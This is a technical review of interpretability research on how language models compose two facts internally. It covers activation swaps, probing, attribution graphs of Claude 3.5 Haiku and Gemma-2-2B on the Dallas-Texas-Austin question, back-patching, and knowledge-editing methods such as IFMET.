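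Shi's experiments make it less likely that the answer alone explains the result. Shi fine-tuned models on altered facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new facts correctly at least 97% of the time, but with existing training methods they answered only 21–28% of the two-hop questions that depended on them. Shi then took a state from a neutral sentence about the new bridge entity, such as "This is about Japan", where the model has no question to answer, and inserted it at the end of the description. This raised accuracy to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, 35–45% in Llama-3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. States for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

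The reverse also worked. In models that Shi had trained to represent the new entity at that position, restoring the old one cut accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. Together with Shalev Merin's clamp, this result is good evidence that models use the bridge entity represented at the end of the description, at least for well-known facts.

### One pair at both positions

Shalev Merin reports only totals, so the following example is invented to match the most common outcomes. The model outputs "Paris" for a question about Lyon and "Tokyo" for a question about Osaka.

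If we replace the whole state after layer 12 at the last token of "Lyon" with the one from "Osaka", the model answers "Tokyo". It also answers "Tokyo" if we replace only the state's component in the country's subspace. If the replacement comes from "Marseille", the answer stays "Paris".

At the final "is", France is readable after layer 12 in the question about Lyon, and Japan is readable in the question about Osaka. But if the whole state from the Osaka question replaces the one from the Lyon question at that point, the model still answers "Paris". The same is true after layer 20. After layer 24 the swap does produce "Tokyo", but by then the copied state probably contains the answer.

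The simplest explanation is that information from "Lyon" is copied to "is" in later layers, regardless of what "is" already contains about France. The swap at the city's token after layer 16 fits this explanation. By then, "is" has been processed for 16 layers with Lyon in the question, so it should already contain France, but the answer still follows the swapped-in city, such as Osaka, in 72% of pairs.

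The early copy at "is" may still be useful in some circumstances. The swap leaves the city's token intact, so the model can correct a wrong country at "is" by reading the city again. A better test of whether the copy can serve as a backup would block attention to the city from layer 12 on and check whether the model could still answer. Shi's blocking experiment is the closest to this test. The model still gave more than half of its correct answers, so some other position must often contain enough information to answer. After layer 20, about a fifth of Shalev Merin's swaps seem to have stopped working at the city without starting to work at the last token, which also suggests that the words in between matter.

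### What earlier readings at the last token can show

Many earlier studies decoded the bridge entity at the last token, and some treated the decoded entity as a step towards the answer. Biran and colleagues, for example, took successful decoding as a sign that information had moved from e1. In Qwen2.5-7B, such decoding would succeed at least eight layers before the state at that position began to control the answer. It can therefore show that information about the country has arrived, but not when the transfer that the answer depends on happens. *Layer-Order Inversion* has a similar weakness, because its account relies heavily on the order in which entities become decodable at the last token.

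The second hop may still take place at the last token. For this test, Shalev Merin reports results at layers 20 and 24 but none in between, and in that gap the model could fetch the country from the city's token and use it to recall the capital. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues found that swaps at the last token began to work after "Texas" became readable there and just before "Austin" did, so the model may use "Texas" at that token for a layer or two.

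The flat result in early and middle layers appears in several models, and on prompts simpler than two-hop questions. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped whole states in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, using simple prompts such as "The capital of France is". In early and middle layers, swapping the state at the word "France" changed the answer to match the other country in 90% to 100% of cases, while swapping the state at the final token did so in about 2%. In late layers, the swap at "France" changed the answer in 2% to 4% of cases, and the swap at the final token in 88% to 97%. This shift occurred about two-thirds of the way through Llama-3-8B and nine-tenths of the way through Qwen2.5-3B.

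Agarwal also found that the final token's state affects the answer in the middle layers. Copying that state from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France often produced "French". At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79% to 86% of comparable cases, while the model gave the other prompt's answer ("Japanese") in at most 11%. The state at the final token therefore controls which relation the model applies well before it controls which entity the model applies it to. This rules out one explanation of Shalev Merin's result, that the model ignores any change at the final token until late layers. Agarwal did not measure whether the country was readable at the final token, and the comparison of positions used only 83 pairs of prompts.

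### A failed probe does not prove absence

Conversely, a model may have information that a probe cannot find. Shalev Merin tested this on four models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two looped transformers called Ouro, using arithmetic word problems. A standard probe predicted the last digit of one number in the problem from the hidden state at the last token. The digit appeared in the question, so there was no doubt about what to look for. The probe was right only 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. With 45,000 training questions, the best result was 52%.

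Shalev Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the copies' average hidden state from the hidden state of each copy. What remained could only come from the digit. A probe trained on these differences was then tested on new kinds of question. It read the digit correctly in 79% to 88% of cases on average in three of the models, and in at least 92% in the fourth. The digit was present in the hidden states, but it changed them so little that ordinary differences between questions obscured it.

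The same method detected words that had no bearing on the problem. When Shalev Merin added a sentence about park benches, their colour was readable at the last token almost every time in the smaller Ouro model. A probe that seems to find a computed result at that position may therefore be detecting the words that the result depends on.

Information can also matter where it is hard to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this and the reverse in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the image showing the objects influenced the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from those parts, but changing them had no effect. For two-hop questions, a map of where the bridge entity is readable could therefore miss positions that matter and include some that don't.

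### Adding or erasing the bridge entity

Researchers had been intervening on the bridge entity since 2023, though with less specific tests. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, tried to supply it to models that had apparently failed to recall it. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". At one attention layer, they added a vector for "The Great Barrier Reef":

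a_new = a + τ B Wᵀ

Here a is the attention layer's output, B marks each token of the bridge entity's name with a 1, W is the output layer's matrix, and τ sets the strength. The operation roughly reverses a vocabulary projection by turning words into a hidden-state vector. For the coral reef prompt, it raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

They used 106 prompts they wrote by hand and 1,000 that a program generated from templates, and searched for the injection layer and strength that worked best. As a control, they injected common words in place of the bridge entity. The table gives the average probability of the right answer when the prompt described the bridge entity and when the prompt named it, followed by the average percentage change in that probability from each injection.

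| Model and prompts | Described | Named | Bridge entity injected | Common words injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 8.7% | 15.7% | +45% | −8% to −6% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 15.7% | 28% | +68% | −10% to −4% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.09% | 0.07% | +424% | −17% to +2% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.20% | 0.23% | +204% | +4% to +18% |

The 424% gain is the least convincing of the four. It starts from an average probability below 0.1%. Naming the bridge entity in the prompt did not help GPT-2 Small, so the injection is very unlikely to have worked by restoring a missing first hop. The injected words may have just made related words more likely. The handwritten prompts are better evidence because naming the entity did help the model there.

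Common words are also a weak control, because "apple" is less related to Australia than "The Great Barrier Reef" is, whether or not the model composes two facts. Injecting a different reef and checking for its location would have been a stronger test. Even a perfect injection would show only that a model can use the bridge entity when someone supplies it, not that it normally uses one.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, came closer to that second question by removing the bridge entity. They used 1,000 two-hop questions from MQuAKE with LLaMA-2-7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B. In vocabulary projections at the last token, the bridge entity's probability peaked in earlier layers than the answer's, on average. To test whether it mattered, they changed the last token's hidden state after one layer in three steps:

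1. Project the state onto the vocabulary.
2. Lower the scores of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest score of any token, leaving the other scores alone.
3. Calculate the hidden state that comes closest to producing those scores, and let the model continue from it.

In both models, erasing these tokens in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the right answer. Erasing the same number of random tokens had almost no effect.

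This result appears to conflict with Shalev Merin's finding that the last token of Qwen2.5-7B had no control over the country in similar layers. The models and questions differ, but the erasure also has problems. The bridge entity's tokens presumably had high scores in those layers, so pushing them to the bottom changes the hidden state more than pushing down random tokens, which mostly had low scores already. The output directions for "France" and "Paris" may also overlap, so erasing one could partly erase the other. Li and colleagues also measured a fall in probability, which can be far too small to change an answer. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* likewise reports that information about the bridge entity at the last token affects the probability of the answer.

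Li and colleagues then looked for the components responsible for failures. They ran each failed two-hop question alongside the one-hop question that names the bridge entity, and copied one attention or MLP output at a time from the one-hop run into the two-hop run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 helped most. They made this change permanent with an edit called CREME, which changes the weights of one attention layer so that the two-hop question produces the output recorded from the one-hop question.

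After the edit, LLaMA-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than its original wrong answer in 87.5% of cases, up from 59.5%. For paraphrases of the question, the share rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. The most informative test used other questions with the same first hop. If an edit makes the model recall Edgar Allan Poe as the creator of the detective C. Auguste Dupin, it should help the model answer where Dupin's creator died as well as what nationality he was. The probability of the right answer rose by 127% on average for these other questions, but by 1,700% for the edited ones. The baselines differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that much of what the edit inserts is the answer to one question, and only part is the bridge entity.

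Their replication of the memory injection method on LLaMA-2-7B gives stronger evidence against it. Injections raised the right answer's probability by 221% on the original questions but by only 32% on other questions with the same first hop. On unrelated questions, where the original answer was wrong, they raised its probability by 2,672%, though from a base of 0.3%. If the model were using the injected entity to complete a second hop, the injection should not make that answer more likely on unrelated questions.

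### Unnatural states and narrow tests

Interventions can also mislead, because they may put a model into a state that never arises naturally. For example, clamping the country to Japan while the model processes Lyon makes it represent a Japanese city that is otherwise identical to Lyon. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such departures from normal states are common across many methods. In synthetic examples, these departures could activate hidden pathways and still produce exactly the behaviour the researchers had predicted.

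*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing only a subspace can succeed through a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal runs, though Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens. The clamp at the city's token could in principle have worked this way. The whole-state swap gave a similar result (85% against 79%) and is less exposed to this problem because it inserts a state that the model produced in an otherwise identical sentence. At the last token, swapping even the whole state changed nothing, so the null result there does not depend on having chosen the right subspace.

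The experiment's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Shalev Merin tested one pair of relations in one model from 2024, on facts that the model almost never got wrong. The country was also an unusually strong signal, and a clamp might miss a fainter one. In small transformers that Shalev Merin trained on arithmetic, a similar clamp sometimes failed to detect a value that the model used. This happened when removing the inputs' own contribution left only about a third of the value's directions. If the bridge entity is a singer's mother or a company's chief executive, an answer that doesn't change under the clamp could mean either that the model bypassed the bridge entity or that the clamp missed most of it.

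## Tracing Dallas, Texas and Austin with attribution graphs

Shalev Merin had to choose in advance which part of the hidden state to test, and the directions that separated the countries also separated their capitals. With attribution graphs, researchers instead start from the word the model is about to write and trace back to the features that contributed to it, without assuming that a state or country will be among them. If they find features for Texas, they can change those and leave the features for Dallas and Austin alone.

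*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Largely the same team at Anthropic wrote both papers.

### Replacing the MLPs

A graph of individual MLP neurons would be hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the outputs of the MLPs from a much larger set of features. Only about a hundred of these are active at any one token. The transcoder works as follows:

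a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1, ..., ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's reconstruction of what the MLP in layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. This reconstruction uses features from that layer and every earlier one, which is why the transcoder is called "cross-layer". Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises having many features active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

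The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.) To study a single prompt, the researchers build a closer copy, which *Circuit Tracing* calls the local replacement model:

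1. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, as before.
2. Attention patterns, the weights with which each position draws on earlier ones, stay fixed at their values from the original run. So do the denominators that the model uses to rescale its hidden states.
3. At every position and layer, an error term makes up the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.

The error terms guarantee that this copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models produce "Austin" in the same way.

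### Drawing the edges

Once attention is fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input to any later one. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is a sum over every route from s to t that does not pass through another feature. Some of these routes stay in the residual stream at one token, and others go through attention to a later token. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which JumpReLU compares with the threshold.

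Suppose, in an invented example, that a feature promoting "Austin" has a threshold of 2. A Texas feature with activation 6 and weight 0.5 contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3. A feature for naming capitals contributes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a Dallas feature contributes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the error terms contribute 0.4. The total of 5.5 exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active. The Texas feature supplies more than half of that total, and the Dallas feature alone would not have reached the threshold.

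The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then manually groups features with similar roles into "supernodes".

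### The graph for the Dallas question

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features into six groups. Two of them, "Dallas" and "state", correspond to words in the prompt. The other four take more explaining:

- **"Capital"** includes four features that respond most strongly to that exact word. Others respond to the idea more generally, including in Chinese, Turkish and Hindi.
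- **"Texas"** contains several features for different contexts to do with the state. None of them is specific to Dallas or Austin.
- **"Say a capital"** contains features that make the names of capitals more likely. One of them promotes a range of US state capitals.
- **"Say Austin"** contains features that promote the token "Austin". One is most active on landmarks in central Texas.

In the graph, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the "state" features activate the Texas features, while the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. This is the compositional pathway, with Texas as the bridge entity.

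The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku both composes the two facts on this prompt and uses a shortcut.

That edge is hard to interpret for two reasons. It can pass through attention heads, which may store facts themselves, as Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. The transcoder could also compress a chain of several steps in Haiku into a single edge, because a Dallas feature in an early layer can write to the reconstruction of every later MLP. The edge is therefore only suggestive evidence of a direct association, and the graph may overstate how much Haiku relies on one.

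### Suppressing one group at a time

To test whether Haiku itself works as the graph suggests, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features in the original model, one group at a time, to −2 times its normal activation and recorded the new output. The values in the table come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Group suppressed | Most likely next word | Probability of "Austin" |
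|---|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) | 98% |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), then Sacramento (33%) | 3% at most |
| Texas | Nothing above 11% | 6% |
| Capital | Texas (66%) | 2% at most |
| Say a capital | Texas (76%) | 1% |
| State | Austin (91%) | 91% |

When the "Dallas" features are suppressed, the model still names a state capital, but of the wrong state. When either the "capital" or the "say a capital" features are suppressed, it answers "Texas" instead of "Austin". We would expect this if Haiku works out which state is meant separately from the need to name a capital, and then combines the two.

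The effects on other features also fit the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the Texas features to zero but left "say a capital" mostly intact, while suppressing "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged.

The result for Texas bears most directly on the shortcut. Setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal value cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%. The Dallas features stayed fully active, so the direct edge was still there. However, this drop may understate what the shortcut contributes. The Texas features normally push towards "Austin", so reversing them pushes against it, and that could cancel a shortcut that would have been enough by itself. Setting them to zero would better test what remains without Texas.

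### Replacing Texas with somewhere else

If Haiku reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, replacing Texas with another place should produce that place's capital. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the question about Oakland and found a group of California features in the same role. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four other places.

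| Source of the inserted features | Place inserted | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

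These swaps change only the intermediate features. The prompt still contains "Dallas" and the Dallas features remain active, whereas copying the whole hidden state from "Oakland" also replaces the information about the city.

The California features could represent Sacramento, in which case the swap would insert the answer instead of the bridge entity. The suppression results make this less likely, at least for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed largely active and the model wrote "Texas" instead of "Austin". So the Texas features seem to lead to "Austin" only when the model also represents that the question is about a capital. Inserting the California features into a question about a governor or a state bird would further test whether they represent the state.

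British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire required features at eight times their usual activation, four times the strength that US states needed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt, which seems reasonable because the prompt asks about a state. However, activations that high put the model in a very unnatural condition, so the California and Georgia results are better evidence than the striking Constantinople result.

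### The same prompt in an open model

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's weights, so replications have to use open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for making attribution graphs, and tried the Dallas question on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They again found Texas features at the word "Dallas", and they found California features in the graph for Oakland.

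They then set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and the California features to 10 times theirs, in layers 16 to 21. The table shows the model's most likely next tokens before and after.

| Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Austin (44.1%) | Sacramento (30.3%) |
| not (7.7%) | San (11.2%) |
| the (5.3%) | Austin (8.7%) |
| Texas (4.1%) | not (7.7%) |
| Fort (3.6%) | the (4.1%) |

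The top answer changes as it did in Haiku, but less cleanly. "San" probably begins the name of another Californian city, such as San Francisco, so the model sometimes responds to the new state without producing its capital. "Austin" also keeps about a fifth of its original probability. The direct pathway could explain this, or the researchers may have missed some of the features representing Texas.

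In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a mixture of paths in Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model activates Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", while other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. Because "capital" comes after "Dallas" in this prompt, any Texas features at "Dallas" arise before the model has processed the word "capital".

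Both Haiku and Gemma therefore show a mix of composition and lookup on this question. Nobody has reported how much each pathway contributes. The review gives the Dallas result only for Gemma-2-2B, and its examples from other open models concern different tasks, such as how GPT-2 continues a range of years. These results don't establish whether direct edges are common for other kinds of question.

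### How far the interventions answer the objections

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute could reach the same answer in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and treat their graphs as hypotheses. Their main response is to test each hypothesis on the original model. The Dallas results are good evidence because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento".

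The reply is weaker for the effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues apply each change over a range of layers and block its knock-on effects within that range, so the direct effects on other features there automatically agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

The interventions also don't fully compensate for the graphs' frozen attention patterns. A graph can show that information about Texas reached the final token, but not why that token attended to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so those tests don't measure any effect a feature has by redirecting attention. The "state" features may have such an effect. Suppressing them hardly changed Haiku's answer, which could mean that they matter little, or that they direct attention to the part of the prompt that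 identifies the state.

Such an omission occurred when Lindsey and colleagues traced a prompt asking for the opposite of the French word for "small". A crucial step seemed to work by changing where attention heads attended, which their graph could not show. Hanna and colleagues point to work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that extends the graphs to attention. The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reports that nobody had reproduced that extension on an open model as of August 2025.

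The groups are also a matter of judgement. The feature for landmarks in central Texas could belong with "Texas", but Lindsey and colleagues put it in "say Austin" because of the token it promotes. Moving it would change the edges between the two groups and the effect of suppressing either one. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not have adjusted the groups to fit the results, but other groupings could also be reasonable.

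Transcoders can also break up structure in the original model. The August review gives the example of addition, where other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Haiku's "Texas" is similarly a group of narrower features that people put together. The model may represent the state more simply, such as by a position in a space of places, which would be closer to the country subspace in Qwen2.5-7B.

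Each attribution graph covers one prompt, and the published graphs are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to the August review, error terms account for so much of the graph in many other cases that researchers can't trace the important steps. The Dallas case therefore shows that Haiku can compose two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

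### Grouping features automatically

Checking many prompts by hand is slow, since annotating one graph can take a researcher one or two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group the features in a graph. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups as needed. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

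To check whether the automatic groups made sense, the researchers compared them with human-made groups on 15 graphs. A language model was given a description of a group and had to pick the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% by chance. The two kinds of group scored almost equally on a second test, which used texts instead of feature descriptions. Language models wrote the descriptions and did the scoring, so these tests may favour groups made by another language model.

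Patel and colleagues then ran the method on 100 two-hop questions about capitals in Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. The method found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. When they checked the other three by hand, they found features for the bridge entity in two of them but not in the third.

This largely answers the objection that Dallas is only one example, at least for capitals and for this model. But GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions, so it can infer that Texas should appear and may group loosely related features under that name.

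Setting the bridge entity's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Both interventions are much milder than those in the Dallas experiments, and setting the features to zero avoids pushing against the answer. The same pattern held for questions that Gemma had originally got wrong. In those cases, the model often seems to have represented the right state or country, but too weakly to determine the answer, which places at least part of the failure after the first hop.

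Other researchers group features by what they do rather than by how a language model describes them. Patel and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues (2026) that clusters MLP neurons by their attributions, without a transcoder. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures how features respond to a set of related prompts, and typically reduces a graph to 30 to 50 named groups. For each intervention, it also specifies a control that changes an equal number of random features outside the named groups, spread over the same layers. This control would have strengthened the Dallas experiments. If random features at eight times their usual strength left the answer "Austin" unchanged, it would be harder to attribute the answers "Beijing" and "Constantinople" to the size of the intervention alone.

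## Does the second hop reuse the machinery for single facts?

In the Dallas question, the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku help produce "Austin". The attribution graph doesn't show whether the same weights also produce the completion of "The capital of Texas is". If they do, a model that can complete that prompt correctly should also be able to complete the second hop whenever it identifies Texas early enough. Editing the fact once should then change every two-hop answer that depends on it.

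### Three possibilities and what they predict

The same weights could recall "Austin" both when a prompt names Texas and when the first hop supplies Texas. Later layers could instead hold their own copy of the fact. Or the second hop could work without such a lookup, for example by adding up evidence for Texas and for capitals at the final token.

The second hop can reuse the machinery for single facts only if the model produces the bridge entity before the layers that contain that machinery, because a transformer runs each layer once per token. Suppose, in an invented example, that layers 6 to 10 recall the capital of a named state. Those layers can use Texas if the first hop produces it at layer 5, but not if it first appears at layer 12, even when they process a later word.

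| | Moving a state that encodes the bridge entity | Editing the single fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Moving it below the layers that recall the fact should correct failures. Inserting it above them should not help. | The two-hop answer should change too, if the bridge entity arrives in time. |
| Separate copy | Inserting it later should also work, as long as it is still below the copy. | The old two-hop answer should survive until someone edits the later layers. |
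| Different mechanism | The state of the named entity may not help at any layer. | The two-hop answer may not change wherever the edit is. |

A model could also use one route for some facts and another for others.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the idea that the second hop starts too late by giving hidden states a second pass through some of the layers. Their method, back-patching, works as follows:

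1. Run the two-hop question and save the hidden state at one token after a source layer.
2. Run the same question again, and put the saved state at the same token after an earlier target layer.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers and write its answer.

In the invented example, moving the hidden state from layer 12 to layer 5 would pass the representation of Texas through layers 6 to 10, which store its capital. The table gives the share of failed questions that back-patching corrected. The model could answer each hop of these questions separately.

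| Model | Back-patching at e1 | Back-patching at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These rates are generous because they reflect the best pair of layers for each question: a question counted as corrected if any pair gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B has 3,160. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, back-patching would appear to correct 39% of questions in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. Real pairs are far from independent, since neighbouring ones tend to give the same output. The number of pairs also can't explain the whole pattern, because LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than Pythia 6.9B but about half its success rate. Biran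 and colleagues accept that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions. They also report that it preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct, but this too required only one pair to work for each question, so it doesn't show that back-patching is harmless.

Many of the failures may already have been close to success, since the right answer was decodable at the final token in at least a third of them. Almost any disturbance might therefore have corrected some of them. A control that inserted unrelated changes of the same size would show how many.

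In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at e1 worked mostly with states from low layers, where the model is still resolving the first hop. Those corrections probably help the model find the bridge entity, so they are weak evidence about the second hop. At the final token, back-patching worked best from upper layers to lower ones. This result fits reuse better, although an upper-layer state may already contain the answer and need only a few more layers to strengthen it.

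Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, separated two kinds of failure in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose a model can't name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. In the first kind of failure, it can still answer when the question reaches Russia from another starting point. In the second, it fails from every starting point they tried. The bridge entity (Russia, in this example) was decodable at the last token in 60% to 64% of failures of the first kind, but only 18% to 19% of the second.

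Back-patching tended to work better on the first kind. Copying the state from the end of the description to the last token usually worked better on the second. Yao and colleagues conclude that the bridge entity reaches the last token too weakly in the first kind and doesn't reach it in the second. This explanation is uncertain, because being able to decode an entity at that token is poor evidence that the model uses it. But a missing copy of the second-hop fact can't explain the first kind of failure, because the model can use the same fact, such as "the capital of Russia", as a second hop in another question.

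### Rerouting the bridge entity

The Patchscopes experiment with "the company that created Visual Basic Script" tests the second hop more directly, because it moves the bridge entity into a new prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues separated the two halves of the question, so the hidden state for the company could not contain anything about its chief executive. When they inserted that state at the end of "The current CEO of", the model still answered half of the questions correctly, so the layers above the insertion must have been able to get from the company to its chief executive.

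This is what we would expect if the second hop reused the machinery for single facts, but the evidence is limited. Only 46 of the 1,104 questions that the researchers generated passed their filter, and the model answered 23 of these correctly with rerouting and 9 without. Rerouting could also succeed at any of up to 1,600 combinations of layers for each question. When asked to think step by step, the model answered 36% correctly, but it had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer.

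### Edits that don't carry over

Editing a stored fact is another way to test whether the second hop reuses the machinery for single facts. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* uses the example of changing Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The researchers edited early MLP layers in GPT-J with PMET, a method of the same kind as Meng and colleagues'. The edited model should then be able to answer who is the mayor of Spain's capital, a question that uses the new fact in its first hop. It should also answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of the country where Barcelona is, a question that uses the new fact in its second hop.

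The edited model answered 64% of questions correctly when the new fact was the first hop, but only 3% when it was the second. Shi found a similar gap with AlphaEdit, another early-layer editor. Across three models, accuracy was 30% to 58% when only the first hop had changed and 6% to 12% when only the second had. Yao and colleagues found that WISE, which edits later layers, instead did worse when the edited fact was the first hop, as we would expect if the model completes the first hop before the edit can take effect.

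The paper with the Hartford example attributes the gap to a separate copy of the fact in deeper layers. Its method, IFMET, combines the first edit with a second one, which is fitted to a two-hop prompt and applied to deeper MLPs to try to correct that copy. The table shows the results of leaving out or changing parts of the method.

| Edits to GPT-J | Multi-hop questions | Single edited fact |
|---|---|---|
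| Early layers only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Early layers, then deeper layers with a two-hop prompt (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deeper layers only, with a two-hop prompt | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Early layers, then deeper layers with a single-fact prompt | 17.7% | 100% |
| Early layers, then early layers again with a two-hop prompt | 15.1% | 99.6% |

Only edits that used both a two-hop prompt and the deeper layers helped much. This supports the idea of a separate copy of the fact, but the deeper edit may instead have created a new link from Spain to Hartford, since Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed in a layer that did not store the original fact. The deeper edit alone also made the model state the single fact two-thirds of the time, so the deeper layers influence ordinary recall too, and the two routes may not be very separate.

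The failure of early edits is also ambiguous, because of how narrowly these methods work. Yao and colleagues describe an edited MLP roughly as:

output(x) = Wx + G(x) δ(x)

Here x is the input to the MLP, W holds the original weights and δ(x) is the change the edit makes. The gate G(x) is 1 when x matches the state of the named entity and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first hop produces a state for Spain that differs somewhat from the one the word "Spain" produces. The original weights might still recall "Madrid" from it while the gate stays closed, so the old answer would survive even though the model has only one copy of the fact. AlphaEdit is selective, since it preserved 92% to 99% of the other facts Shi checked. To distinguish a closed gate from a second copy, researchers could delete the original fact from the early layers for every form of the entity and see whether the model could still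 use it as a second hop.

### Facts a model can state but not use

Fine-tuning often teaches a model facts that it can state but can't combine, even though it can change every layer and so should avoid the problem of editing the wrong ones. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models invented facts about people's spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. The models recalled the single facts, but without written steps they answered the two-hop questions at chance level. Training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second into layers 12 to 24 did not help, so the order of storage is probably not the whole problem, although this training also weakened recall of the single facts. When only the first fact was invented and the second came from pretraining, Llama answered about 20% of the two-hop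 questions.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to represent Hay as an output, in a form that makes it write "Hay". Finding out where Hay was born requires a form that works as an input to another lookup. Their 20% result shows that the mismatch can't be complete, because the model had learned the bridge entity only as an output in those questions too.

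Shi tested this idea on the models fine-tuned on altered facts, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship, by measuring how far the description's hidden state was from that of the named entity:

D = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

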